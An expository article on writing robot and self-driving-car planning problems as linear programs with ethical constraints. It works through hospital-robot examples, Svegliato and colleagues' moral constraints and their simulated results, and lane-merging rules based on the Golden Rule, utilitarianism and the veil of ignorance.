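# Planning with task constraints and ethical constraints in a mathematical program

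## How a planning problem is written as a mathematical program

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out in advance which actions will achieve a machine's goal. Many of these machines work among people, and their designers want them to meet ethical requirements as well as finish the task. A hospital delivery robot should not wake the patients, and a self-driving car should not speed past a school. A planner can treat the task and the ethical requirement as separate parts of one optimisation problem, or as a sequence of problems that a computer solves in order of priority. The two may conflict in either case, and then it matters which one is compromised and whether the machine is still certain to finish its task.

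Designers could more easily adjust the machine's reward for the task until its behaviour looks acceptable. In *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems*, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2020) object that such ad hoc adjustments blend task and ethical considerations, which have no common measure, and that the resulting behaviour is often unpredictable. They propose an objective, "a set of constraints that represents the task", and one extra constraint for the ethics. Constraints that represent a task do not necessarily guarantee its completion, as writing out the program makes clear.

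### Objective, constraints and a small example

A mathematical program is a problem of finding the best value of some quantity, the objective, among all choices that satisfy certain conditions, the constraints. A plan that satisfies every constraint is called feasible. The program is linear when the objective and the constraints only add up the unknowns after multiplying each by a fixed number. Solvers handle linear programs well, using techniques such as the simplex method.

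A hospital robot has to carry medicine from the pharmacy to a patient's room. It can drive through a ward, which takes 4 minutes and causes one disturbance, or around the ward, which takes 10 minutes and causes none. It can also wait at the pharmacy for a minute, which causes no disturbance. The objective might be to minimize the total time, and a constraint might require that the robot cause no disturbance. The route through the ward is then infeasible, however fast it is.

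This case can be solved by inspection, but real planners face long chains of decisions whose outcomes depend on chance. These problems are usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each transition, and the probability of starting in each state. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) models a car this way. Each state is either a location in a city or a road with a certain speed and amount of pedestrian traffic. When the car turns onto a road, the traffic is light with probability 0.8 and heavy with probability 0.2. A solution to an MDP is a policy, a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action.

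An MDP may run forever, so planners commonly keep the total reward finite by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. A stochastic shortest path problem is an MDP with no discount factor that has a start state, one or more goal states and a cost for each action. The aim is to reach a goal at the lowest expected total cost. A policy that reaches a goal with probability 1 is called proper. The hospital robot's problem is a very small example, with two states (the pharmacy and the room), three actions and no randomness.

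### Counting actions

The natural unknown in a planning problem is the policy, but the expected cost is not a linear function of the policy. In *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models*, Manne (1959) instead used one variable for each pair of state and decision, representing their joint probability. The published version, *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions* (1960), applied the idea to inventory control and offered it as a possible alternative to the functional equations of dynamic programming, which compute the value of each state from the values of its successors. D'Epenoux's *A Probabilistic Production and Inventory Problem* (1963) combined dynamic and linear programming for problems with time discounting.

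Planners today use expected counts instead of Manne's probabilities. For each state s and action a, the variable x(s, a) is the expected number of times that the robot takes action a in state s over the whole run. These variables are the policy's occupancy measures. The expected cost is the sum of each count times the cost of that action, so it is linear in the counts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes optimising a policy as a nonconvex problem in the policy's own parameters but a linear program in the occupancies.

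This form also makes it easy to limit any other quantity that builds up over a run, such as disturbances, which is why planners with ethical requirements favour it. Each such quantity is a weighted sum of the same counts, so a limit on it adds only one linear inequality. *Heuristic Search in Dual Space for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Trevizan, Thiébaux and colleagues, 2016) compares this with the formulation whose unknowns are the expected remaining costs from each state. In that formulation, limiting a second cost requires multiplying policy variables by value variables, so the problem is no longer convex.

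Not every list of non-negative numbers is a set of counts that some policy could produce. If the robot leaves a room three times and enters it once, something is wrong. The flow constraints exclude such lists. Guillot and Stauffer (2017), in *The Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, derive them by following the process through time. Whenever the robot is in a state other than the goal it takes exactly one action, so the probability of being in state s at a given step equals the summed probabilities of all the actions it might take there. That same probability also equals the summed probabilities of all the actions at the previous step, each multiplied by its chance of leading to s. Now add these equalities over all steps. The actions taken in s add up to out(s), the expected number of departures. The actions that lead to s add up to in(s), the expected number of arrivals. The only visit that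 no earlier action explains is the one at the very beginning, and so

- out(s) − in(s) = 1 for the start state,
- out(s) − in(s) = 0 for every other state that is not a goal.

Guillot and Stauffer observe that when every action has a certain outcome, these are the standard network-flow equations for finding a shortest path on a map. When outcomes are uncertain, each unit of flow divides among the possible next states in proportion to their probabilities.

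Once the solver has found the best counts, the robot's policy is to take action a in state s with probability x(s, a) / out(s). If out(s) is zero, the robot never visits s, so *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) allows any action there. The solver can work with counts alone without losing anything, because a policy computed this way has exactly the counts it was computed from, as *Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems via the Linear Programming Dual* (2019) states for the discounted version of the program.

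The division can give probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, but the planner never needs them when the program has only flow constraints. *On the Optimality of Pure Strategies* (*Management Science*, 1960) proved for Manne's program that some optimal solution uses a single decision in each state. The planner may need them when the program also limits a second quantity. If the hospital allows the robot half a disturbance per delivery on average, then under the best policy the robot drives through the ward with probability 0.5 and takes 7 minutes on average. The limit holds only in expectation, since on any particular run the robot disturbs either one patient or none. Trevizan and colleagues stress that their own bounds also hold only in expectation.

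### The robot's program, and whether it must arrive

Let w be the expected number of trips through the ward, r the number of trips round it and h the number of one-minute waits. All three actions start from the pharmacy. A wait also ends there, while either trip ends in the patient's room. The program of the stochastic shortest path problem is then

```
minimise     4w + 10r + h
subject to   (w + r + h) − h = 1      pharmacy: departures minus returns
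             w + r = 1                room: arrivals
             w, r, h ≥ 0
```

The solution sets w to 1 and the other two variables to 0, which gives a delivery time of 4 minutes. The program does not yet include disturbances. Their expected number is w, so a hospital that wants to limit them would put an upper bound on w.

*Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (Schmalz and Trevizan, 2025) describes programs of this kind as a network in which one unit of flow enters at the start and all of it must reach the goals. A robot that waits forever sends no flow to the room, so no feasible solution corresponds to it. The conservation equations already rule this out, which makes the arrival equation redundant. In the robot's case, the arrival equation repeats the pharmacy equation once the waits cancel. In general, every action leads to some state, so adding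 up the conservation equations of all the non-goal states shows that arrivals at the goal equal 1.

The constraints allow long delays. For example, w = 1 and h = 50 satisfy all of them, and the corresponding policy waits with probability 50/51 at each decision and delivers after 54 minutes on average. Only the objective, which counts one minute for each wait, rules out such plans.

Discounting changes the flow equations. Liu and Li (2026), in *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, give the standard definition, in which an action at step t adds γᵗ to the count instead of 1. If d(s) is the probability of starting in s, the equation for each state becomes

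out(s) = d(s) + γ · in(s).

Guillot and Stauffer note that discounting is equivalent to a fixed chance, 1 − γ, that the process ends after any action. Flow now leaves at every step, wherever the robot is, and none of it has to pass through the goal. *Measurized Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that the discounted counts sum to 1/(1 − γ), and this total is the same whether or not the robot delivers.

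For example, suppose the robot stays in the patient's room after a delivery without penalty, and let u be the discounted number of steps it spends there. Each action counts as one step, however many minutes it takes. The equations are w + r + h = 1 + γh for the pharmacy and u = γ(w + r) + γu for the room. With γ = 0.8, an immediate trip through the ward gives w = 1 and u = 4. Waiting forever gives h = 5 and zero for all other variables, which also satisfies both equations.

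Whether the robot delivers the medicine therefore depends on the objective, including the discount factor γ, which most people would regard as a technical convenience. Waiting forever counts as 5 discounted minutes and the ward route as 4, so the robot drives through the ward. If the hospital forbids the ward, the robot must choose between the way round, which counts as 10, and waiting forever, which still counts as 5. The optimal plan is then never to leave the pharmacy. At γ = 0.95, waiting forever would count as 20, and the robot would go round. The two options are equal at γ = 0.9.

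Svegliato and colleagues (2021) use a discounted program of this kind for a self-driving car. Their constraints keep the occupancies consistent and non-negative, while the rewards encourage the car to reach its destination. A stay action takes 120 seconds at any location except the goal, where it takes no time. This incentive may well be enough in practice, since a turn takes only 5 seconds, but it does not guarantee arrival, and its strength depends on the other numbers in the model. Svegliato and colleagues also say that a developer can use a stochastic shortest path problem instead when the task has start and goal states.

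Only the plain form of that choice guarantees that the robot reaches the goal. To handle dead ends, which are states from which the robot cannot reach the goal, Trevizan and colleagues add a variable to each state for flow that escapes there at a large penalty. The flow that reaches the goal and the flow that escapes must then sum to 1, so failure is feasible but heavily penalized.

### Three meanings of "primary"

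Writers on planning with several demands often call one of them primary. This can mean that the demand is stated first in the program, that the solver deals with it first, or that it prevails when two demands conflict. In a mathematical program, one of these can be true without the others, even though they go together in ordinary speech. The statement "the task is primary" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies which is meant.

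In Trevizan and colleagues' constrained problems, the program minimises the primary cost, which is on its first line, and sets an upper bound on each secondary cost. Their example is a search-and-rescue drone that misses as few targets as possible while keeping its mission time, battery use and probability of entering dangerous areas within limits. When the costs conflict, the primary cost rises so that the secondary costs stay within their bounds. If the hospital robot's primary cost is minutes and its secondary cost is disturbances, with a bound of zero, the robot goes round the ward, which takes 10 minutes instead of 4 but causes no disturbances.

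*Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, 2022) studies problems whose objectives have a strict order of importance. The planner solves for the primary objective first. It finds the lowest expected value of that cost, sets it as an upper bound, with some slack if the designer allows it, and minimises the next cost under that bound. If a robot's primary objective is to minimise minutes, it first finds that the minimum is 4. With no slack, it must then take the ward route, even though this wakes a patient. Minutes take priority because the bound restricts the second program. Without the bound, solving for minutes first would not guarantee the fastest route.

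Miura and colleagues also use "primary objective" in the other sense, to mean whichever cost a given program minimises. In the hospital case, minutes would be the primary objective of the first program and a constraint in the second, although their priority stays the same throughout.

### What the task constraints require

The constraints within a single program are not ranked. The program in *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems* lists the flow equations, then the condition that no count is negative, and then the extra ethical constraint, but reordering them would not change which plans are feasible. A plan that violates any constraint is infeasible, whatever its value, so only the objective can be compromised. If two constraints contradict each other, the solver reports that the problem has no solution, rather than dropping the less important constraint. Miura and colleagues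 cite this risk as a drawback of constrained problems whose bounds are too tight.

Whether the task can give way to an ethical constraint depends on which part of it the designer has written as a constraint. The flow equations require a robot's movements to be consistent with the world's given transitions. In the discounted program, every policy satisfies them, including doing nothing. They are task constraints in the sense that they contain the map on which the task takes place. The preference for completing the task, and for completing it quickly, is in the objective, which is the only part that can give way to an ethical constraint. The plain goal-directed program also makes arrival a constraint, with the same priority as the ethical ones, but deliveries in 4, 10 and 54 minutes all satisfy it.

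Suppose the hospital forbids the robot from going through the ward, and building work closes the way round it. The goal-directed program then has no feasible plan, so the designer learns that something has to change. The discounted program still has a feasible plan, in which the robot waits at the pharmacy for ever. Svegliato and colleagues (2020) warn that an ethical framework may prevent a system from completing its task, and they propose testing for this by checking whether any policy satisfies the ethical requirement. The discounted program passes this test because waiting disturbs nobody, even though the robot never completes its task.

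## A self-driving car with one moral constraint added to its program

In 2020, Svegliato and colleagues published a program that describes the task in every line except the last, which concerns ethics. In 2021, Svegliato and colleagues developed this into a design for what they call an ethically compliant autonomous system and tested it on a simulated self-driving car. A developer of such a system writes a decision-making model, an ethical context and a moral principle.

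The decision-making model holds the information the machine needs for its task. For the car, this is an MDP with a city map, the speed limits and the time each manoeuvre takes, and it contains no moral information. The ethical context holds the information needed to judge the car's conduct, such as a list of forbidden states or a table of penalties. The moral principle is a test that uses both to classify a policy as either moral or immoral, with no grades in between. The test applies to the policy as a whole, so speeding on one road can be acceptable in one policy and unacceptable in another that also speeds elsewhere.

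The planner looks for the policy with the highest task value among those that satisfy the principle. Svegliato and colleagues call this the optimal moral policy, and they call the best policy without any principle the optimal amoral policy. If the amoral policy satisfies the principle, the two can be the same, and following the principle doesn't lower the task value. Otherwise the task value falls, and they measure the loss by the price of morality, which is the largest difference, across all states, between the values of the two policies. They call the system realizable if at least one policy satisfies the principle.

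A solver cannot work with a test on policies directly, so the developer rewrites the principle as a condition on the occupancy measures x(s, a). Svegliato and colleagues show that this is always possible. Since the counts determine the policy's probabilities, any condition on the policy is also a condition on the counts. The resulting moral constraint may be complicated. If it is linear, the simplex method still works, but they expect that principles for utilitarianism or Kantianism may need nonlinear programming. With a moral constraint c(x), the whole program is

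```
maximise     Σ x(s, a) · R(s, a)            expected task reward
subject to   out(s) = d(s) + γ · in(s)      for every state s
             x(s, a) ≥ 0                    for every state s and action a
             c(x)                           moral constraint
```

where R(s, a) is the average reward for taking action a in state s.

### Why they leave the reward alone

A developer could instead subtract something from the car's reward whenever it drives too fast near pedestrians. The reward is measured in seconds, so the developer would have to decide how many seconds a breach is worth, a kind of conversion that Svegliato and colleagues reject. They also argue that a small change to the objective can cause a large change in behaviour. If the hospital robot's penalty for each disturbance is 5.9 minutes, the ward route totals 9.9 minutes and the robot wakes a patient on every delivery,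 but if the penalty is 6.1 minutes, it never wakes anyone.

Another alternative is an ethical governor, a module that permits or prohibits each action just before the machine takes it. Svegliato and colleagues call this myopic. A governor can slow a car that has already turned into a street full of pedestrians, whereas a planner with a constraint on the whole policy can send it down a different street. Svegliato and colleagues know of only one earlier system that both follows explicit rules and looks ahead, by Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018). They say it cannot guarantee ethical behaviour because it gives real-valued weights to both the task and the norms. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein claim such a guarantee for the added constraint in a follow-up paper, *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*.

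Keeping the parts separate also lets engineers work on the task while ethicists work on the ethical context. The software library Morality.js is built this way. In the example on the npm page for its package, *morality*, the programmer describes a small grid with walls and a goal, lists three forbidden squares in a separate object, and passes both to one solving function. The programmer can change the ethics by replacing the second object.

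Svegliato and colleagues first demonstrated the library in 2020 with a robot that crosses a reading room. It moves one square at a time and has a small chance of slipping sideways. Its duties are to operate quietly and keep its distance from people. The robot took a longer path than it would have without these duties, and the price of morality was 12.7, or 15.2%.

### The three moral constraints

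In their 2021 paper, Svegliato and colleagues give constraints based on divine command theory, prima facie duties and virtue ethics. They present these as simplified examples that may not capture every nuance of the theories. In the formulas, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

Divine command theory holds that the morality of an action depends on whether a divine entity commands or forbids it. The developer lists the forbidden states, and the constraint is

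T(s, a, f) · x(s, a) = 0, for every state s, action a and forbidden state f.

A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so any action that might lead to a forbidden state must have a count of zero. In the reading room, the robot would be unable to drive alongside a forbidden square, because each such move carries a slight risk of slipping into it.

The theory of prima facie duties holds that people have several fundamental duties, which can contradict each other. For each duty the developer sets a penalty for neglecting it in a given state, and then chooses a tolerance τ for the total. If p(s′) is the sum of the penalties for all duties that the machine neglects in s′, the constraint is

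Σ x(s, a) · T(s, a, s′) · p(s′) ≤ τ, summed over all s, a and s′.

The duties constraint is a single inequality, however large the model, and adding it makes the model a constrained MDP, which is a well-known class. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) defines a constrained MDP as an MDP with any number of cost functions, each with its own bound on the accumulated cost. The duties constraint has one cost function and one bound, so all the duties share one tolerance. A car can then neglect one duty more if it neglects another less, at a rate set by the penalties. The developer therefore has to put every duty on a common scale, which is close to the blending of task and ethics that Svegliato and colleagues object to. A separate bound for each duty would avoid the common scale and add only one inequality per duty.

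According to virtue ethics, an action is right if a virtuous person, acting in character, would perform it in a similar situation. The developer supplies trajectories, which are records of the states that a moral exemplar passed through and the actions the exemplar took there. The constraint is

- x(s, a) ≤ 1 if some trajectory contains action a in state s,
- x(s, a) ≤ 0 if none does.

The car can switch from following one exemplar to following another wherever their trajectories share a state. It must avoid any state that no exemplar visited, because every action there has a count of zero.

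### Checking the formulas on small cases

The results under this heading are derived here from the published formulas and do not appear in the papers. The hospital robot is enough for most of them. Suppose the hospital allows at most τ disturbances per delivery on average, with τ between 0 and 1. Waiting never helps, so the program reduces to

```
minimise     4w + 10r
subject to   w + r = 1
             w ≤ τ                moral constraint
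             w, r ≥ 0
```

As with the earlier limit of half a disturbance, the solver sends the robot through the ward as often as allowed. It sets w = τ, so the average delivery takes 10 − 6τ minutes. With τ = 0.6, the robot should drive through the ward on 60% of deliveries and take 6.4 minutes on average.

The solver returns counts, which the developer still has to turn into a policy. The 2021 paper gives two ways to do this: dividing the counts to get probabilities, as above, or picking the action with the largest count in each state. Nashed and colleagues give only the second rule. With τ = 0.6 the ward has the largest count, so under this rule the robot always goes through the ward and causes one disturbance per delivery, although the hospital allows only 0.6.

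| Disturbances allowed (τ) | Minutes with probabilities | Disturbances with probabilities | Minutes with most frequent action | Disturbances with most frequent action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 7.6 | 0.4 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 0.6 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

At τ = 0.4 the same rule fails in the other direction, because the robot keeps within the limit but takes 2.4 minutes longer than necessary. The claimed guarantee therefore holds only if the robot actually randomises. A hospital that does not want its robot to choose at random could forbid randomisation in the program itself. The robot would then always go round the ward under any limit below 1.

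The discount factor causes a different problem in the duties constraint. The definition of the moral principle counts each penalty in full whenever it occurs, but the occupancy measure in the constraint multiplies a penalty at step t by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a penalty at step 20 counts for about 0.12 of its full value. Suppose a car neglects a duty with a penalty of 1 at every step from step 22 onwards. The penalties total 0.98 in the constraint, which is within a tolerance of 1, but their total under the definition is infinite.

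Penalties are never negative, so discounting can only lower the total. Every policy that satisfies the principle therefore satisfies the constraint, but so do some policies that violate the principle. The cleanest fix is to use a stochastic shortest path problem, which has no discount factor, so the two totals are equal. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) also avoids discounting in its ethical constraint, by limiting the undiscounted probability of reaching a state. A developer could instead write the discount into the moral principle, but would then have to defend the view that harm matters less the later it happens.

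The exemplar constraint can also fail in the opposite way and reject good behaviour. It caps the count of every permitted action at 1, but a discounted count can be as high as 1/(1 − γ). In the discounted version of the hospital robot with γ = 0.8, suppose the exemplar goes round the ward and then stays in the patient's room. A robot that copies this exactly has a count of 1 for the trip and 4 for staying. Since 4 exceeds the cap, the constraint excludes the only plan that imitates the exemplar, and the solver finds no acceptable plan. Raising the cap to 1/(1 − γ) fixes this. Another fix, which also works without discounting, is to remove the cap on permitted actions and keep only the caps of 0 on the others.

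The trajectories must also include the action of staying at the destination. A trajectory, as defined, ends with a state and no action, so if the exemplar's record stops on arrival, no action is permitted at the goal and the flow equations cannot hold there.

A smaller discrepancy is that the principles for forbidden states and for exemplars apply to the policy's action in every state, including states the machine never reaches, while the constraints affect only states that it does reach. The constraints seem closer to what a developer would want, because a developer doesn't need a moral exemplar for a road the car will never take. Another is that the published objective adds up the rewards for all possible next states without multiplying each by its probability. For example, a 5-second turn that leads to either light or heavy traffic would count as 10 seconds. The program at the start of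 this section uses the average reward, which matches the papers' definition of value.

### What the ethics cost the simulated car

In the simulation, the car drives between places in a city on city streets, county roads and highways, which have speed limits of 25, 45 and 75 miles per hour. On each road, it observes the pedestrian traffic, then accelerates to a low, normal or high speed (10 miles per hour below the limit, at the limit or 10 above it) and cruises to the next location. Accelerating by 10 miles per hour takes 2 seconds. The reward depends only on time, so without a moral constraint the car takes the shortest route at high speed.

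Svegliato and colleagues tried two or three settings of each constraint:

- For forbidden states, they first ruled out hazardous driving, meaning high speed on any road. They then also ruled out inconsiderate driving, meaning normal speed in heavy traffic.
- The duties were smooth operation, which the car neglects by driving at low speed in light traffic, and careful operation, which it neglects by driving at high speed or at normal speed in heavy traffic. The tolerance was 3, 6 or 9.
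- Cautious exemplars drive at normal speed in light traffic and at low speed in heavy traffic. Proactive exemplars avoid highways and crowded places, here the school and the college.

The table gives the price of morality on three trips, as a percentage of the value of the optimal amoral policy.

| Moral constraint | Setting | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
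| Forbidden states | Hazardous | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Forbidden states | Hazardous and inconsiderate | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties | Tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties | Tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Duties | Tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Exemplars | Cautious | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Exemplars | Cautious and proactive | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

Most of these increases in travel time come from driving more slowly. Keeping to the speed limit instead of exceeding it by 10 miles per hour lengthens the cruising time by 40% on a city street, 22% on a county road and 13% on a highway. Ruling out hazardous driving adds between 14.55% and 20.12%, as expected from a mixture of these roads.

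The cautious exemplars reduce the car's performance by exactly as much as the longer list of forbidden states because both lead to the same driving. If the car may not drive at high speed, or at normal speed in heavy traffic, the fastest it can go is normal speed in light traffic and low speed in heavy traffic, which is how the cautious exemplars drive. A tolerance of zero for the duties would also produce this driving. At these settings, then, the choice among three rather different ethical theories affects only how the developer writes the requirement.

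The duties rows continue a series that starts at the strictest setting, a tolerance of zero. On the first trip, the added travel time falls from 21.13% at that setting to 16.07%, 11.96% and 7.91%. Each step saves slightly less than the one before, as it does on the other two trips. Linear programs behave like this when a bound is relaxed, because the solver first uses the tolerance where it saves the most time per unit of penalty. The paper describes the penalties only as low and high, so it is unclear how many breaches a tolerance of 9 allows. In the example route for that tolerance, the car uses its allowance on the first road, where it drives at normal speed in heavy traffic and chooses randomly between normal and high speed in light traffic.

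The last row of the table does not fit the formula. Svegliato and colleagues report that the price of morality rises with more moral trajectories. But their constraint permits an action if any trajectory contains it, so adding proactive trajectories to the cautious ones can only permit more actions. The price should then stay the same or fall, but on the second trip it rises from 22.35% to 94.43%. The results would make sense if every exemplar had to be both cautious and proactive, driving cautiously and also avoiding the highways and crowded places. In the published example, the car with both kinds of exemplar takes five roads to the office instead of three. That detour plausibly explains the high prices, but they are not results for the constraint as written.

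Nashed and colleagues define the price of morality as the largest loss over all states because, they argue, a mean or median could be small even when the loss in a few states is severe. Their choice is cautious, but it has a drawback when the program has a single starting point. The solver then determines the policy only in the states the car might visit, and the value in any other state depends on the action the software assigns by default. A poor default action on a road the car never uses could therefore determine the price of morality for the whole system. Measuring the loss from the starting point would avoid this problem and reflect the loss a passenger would notice.

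### Seven experts and two ways to write a requirement

Svegliato and colleagues also tested whether developers find the constraint easier to use than the reward. They recruited seven experts in planning and robotics who had experience with MDPs but not with ethics. Each received the finished driving model, with the office as the destination, and had to enforce the same moral requirements twice, once by editing the reward and once by setting the duties, penalties and tolerance. They did the two tasks in random order. The car was never to drive at high speed in heavy traffic. It was allowed to drive at high speed in light traffic, or at normal speed in heavy traffic, at most once per trip in expectation.

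With the duties, every policy was optimal for the navigation task and met the requirements with exactly one violation, on average over ten simulations. With the edited reward, most policies failed. Some were faster but had more than one violation, while others had fewer than one but were slower than necessary. The mean development time was 24 minutes with the duties and 45 minutes with the reward.

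The difference in policy quality is the more convincing result because there is a mathematical reason to expect it. Editing the reward leaves only flow constraints in the program, so some optimal plan involves no randomisation, and the expected number of violations can jump from too few to too many as the penalty changes. An explicit limit lets the solver find a plan with exactly one expected violation. The requirement "at most once in expectation" also nearly matches the duties constraint with a tolerance of 1, so the task suited the new method. The difference might have been smaller for a requirement with no number in it.

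The ban on high speed in heavy traffic fits the duties constraint less well. With a tolerance of 1 and a penalty of 100 for this breach, the constraint would still let the car commit it with a probability of about 1 in 100. A heavy penalty works in practice because the solver can produce a better plan by using the tolerance on other breaches. A developer who wanted a strict ban could make high speed in heavy traffic a forbidden state.

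Seven people are too few to show how much time the method saves, and the paper reports no spread or statistical test for the times. The difference between the means comes to 147 minutes over all seven experts, so one person who spent an extra two and a half hours on the reward could account for all of it. The failure counts are a little more informative, but the paper reports only that most policies failed with the reward. If four of the seven failed with the reward and none with the duties, a split as one-sided as this would still occur one time in eight with equally good methods. If all seven failed with the reward and none with the duties, it would occur one time in 64. The study does show that experts without training in ethics can use the method, and that competent people make mistakes when they put moral requirements into a reward.

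The paper does not state the discount factor for its driving model, but it was probably close to 1. With a factor well below 1, a limit of one discounted violation would have let the car commit more than one in the simulations, and the average was exactly one. If so, the error from discounting would be small on trips this short. But the cap on exemplar counts would have ruled out every plan in which the car arrives and stays at its destination, so the software presumably enforces that constraint in some other form.

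### Later work and criticism

Svegliato and colleagues caution that a compliant machine may still do harm if its decision-making model, ethical framework and ethical context do not reflect what developers intend and stakeholders value. They want manufacturers to document the moral requirements, so that an owner could read in the manual that the car's framework considers pedestrians but not wildlife. They suggest combining several moral principles and requiring the policy to satisfy all of them when stakeholders disagree. Each added principle shrinks the set of acceptable policies and may leave none.

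In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) also separate the task from ethics, but their agent learns its policy. The reward describes only the agent's mission, such as getting quickly from one place to another, and a formula in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, prohibits certain classes of behaviour. Such a formula can express obligations that are awkward to write as penalties. However, the method only reaches a constrained local maximum, a policy that small changes cannot improve, while a linear program finds the best policy overall.

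*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) criticises rule-based methods in general because developers have to encode the principles in advance, which makes the systems brittle when a situation is ambiguous or conditions change. How far this applies to the car depends on which constraint it has. If a developer gives each drive at normal speed in heavy traffic a penalty of 1 and sets the tolerance at 1, a car that drives at normal speed on all three roads of its route has an expected total penalty of 0.6 when traffic is heavy 20% of the time, which is within the tolerance. If the share of heavy traffic rises to 50%, the expected penalty of the same policy rises to 1.5 and exceeds the tolerance, but the car will follow that policy until someone updates the model. A ban on driving at normal speed in heavy traffic is unaffected by the change, because it depends only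 on which outcomes are possible and not on how likely they are.

Ghasemi and Crowley also argue that such methods guarantee compliance without cultivating lasting dispositions. By virtue they mean a habit that persists when incentives, partners or circumstances change. The exemplar constraint is named after virtue ethics but falls well short of this, because it is a list of permitted actions in known states and gives the car no guidance in a state that no exemplar has visited. Ghasemi and Crowley still keep constraints in the architecture they propose, where a filter first enforces non-negotiable safety requirements and the system then chooses between a policy based on virtue and one based on outcomes.

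## Lane merging, and what happens when no acceptable plan exists

None of the constraints on the self-driving car covers how its driving affects other people. In their follow-up paper, Nashed and colleagues write constraints that do and test them on a simulated car at roadworks where two lanes narrow to one. Some of these constraints leave the car with no acceptable plan.

### Constraints that refer to other drivers

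Cars queue in two lanes that merge into one, and one of the two lanes has the right of way. At each step, a car in that lane can continue, which stops the other lane from merging, or let a car from the other lane go first. Every car loses 1 point per step until it reaches the single lane, so a state's value for a car is the negative of its expected discounted number of remaining steps in the queue. Without a moral constraint, the car with the right of way always continues.

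The other motorists form the moral community, a philosophical term for everyone whose welfare a decision must take into account. The study models only motorists, though a realistic community for roadworks would also include cyclists, construction workers and emergency vehicles. The developer gives each motorist a set of states and a value for each state.

Two of the three constraints also need correspondence functions and impact functions. A correspondence function gives the probability that another driver is in a certain state when the car is in a given state. For instance, if the car is at the front of the left lane, no other driver can be there. An impact function gives the probability that a move by the car causes a certain move by another driver, as when the car merges and everyone behind it moves up one place. The planner uses these functions to compute now(i, s), the expected value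 of driver i while the car is in state s, and after(i, s, a), the expected value of driver i once the car has taken action a.

The Golden Rule tells people to treat others as they would want others to treat them. Here it becomes a limit on the harm to each driver:

x(s, a) = 0 if now(i, s) − after(i, s, a) > τ for any driver i.

Act utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. The constraint compares totals:

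x(s, a) = 0 if the sum of after(i, s, a) over all drivers is more than τ below the best sum available in s.

The planner can work out which actions these two rules exclude before the solver starts, so both constraints are linear.

The veil of ignorance comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people should choose as if they did not know their own circumstances. The developer lists the features to hide, such as which lane a car is in, and the constraint is

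|V(s) − V(i, s′)| ≤ τ if s and s′ are the same apart from the hidden features,

where V(s) is the car's value and V(i, s′) is that of driver i. Since this limits values and not counts, Nashed and colleagues add it to the other form of the linear program, which has one unknown value per state. It needs no correspondence or impact functions, but the other drivers' states must use the same features as the car's.

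The first two rules can give different results at the same tolerance. Suppose a driver in the closing lane expects to wait 3 more steps and a driver behind the car expects to wait 4. If the car continues, the waits become 3.4 and 3. If it gives way, they become 0 and 4. Continuing adds 0.4 steps to the first driver's wait, so the Golden Rule permits it at any tolerance of 0.4 or more. The total wait is 6.4 steps if the car continues and 4 if it gives way, so the utilitarian constraint permits continuing only at a tolerance of 2.4 or more. At a tolerance of 1, the car may continue under the Golden Rule but must give way under the utilitarian constraint.

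When the car gives way, the driver behind it is delayed by one step. Under the Golden Rule formula, this does not count as a loss, because the driver still has 4 steps to wait. A delay caused by the car counts only if it makes a driver's remaining wait longer.

### From no plan to always continuing

Nashed and colleagues varied the tolerance and recorded how the car behaved. They ran the Golden Rule a second time with an extra probability of causing an accident in some states.

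| Moral constraint | No plan | Always gives way | Mixture | Always continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | never | below 1.80 | 1.80 to 3.80 | from 3.80 |
| Golden Rule | never | never | below 0.48 | from 0.48 |
| Golden Rule with accident risk | below 0.50 | never | never | from 0.50 |
| Veil over lane | below 1.69 | never | never | from 1.69 |
| Veil over whether the car is moving | below 1.50 | never | never | from 1.50 |
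| Veil over both | below 1.78 | never | never | from 1.78 |

The utilitarian constraint always allows a plan because some action in each state has the best total, however bad that total is. Nashed and colleagues count this as an advantage but warn that the resulting policy may be unfit for use, since nothing limits its price of morality. A good total can also include a severe loss to one driver. The Golden Rule limits each driver's loss separately, so sometimes no plan satisfies it. With the accident risk, no plan does until the tolerance reaches 0.50, because in at least one state every action endangers somebody by more than the tolerance allows.

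At a tolerance of 0.50, the car always continues, as it would without ethical constraints. A developer who raises the tolerance until the solver finds a plan therefore gets the amoral policy rather than a compromise.

The veil behaves in the same way, and the set-up explains why. In the lane-merging example, the other drivers' values come from the amoral policy. Suppose that a place in the favoured lane is worth up to 1.69 steps more than the matching place in the other lane. From the worse place, no policy can do better than the amoral one, so the gap between the car there and a driver in the better place is at least 1.69. At a lower tolerance no policy passes, and at 1.69 or above the amoral policy passes unchanged. This veil can stop the car from having a plan but can never make it more considerate. Hiding both features makes more pairs of states comparable, so the largest gap can only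 grow, here to 1.78. (The veil results are for deterministic policies only.)

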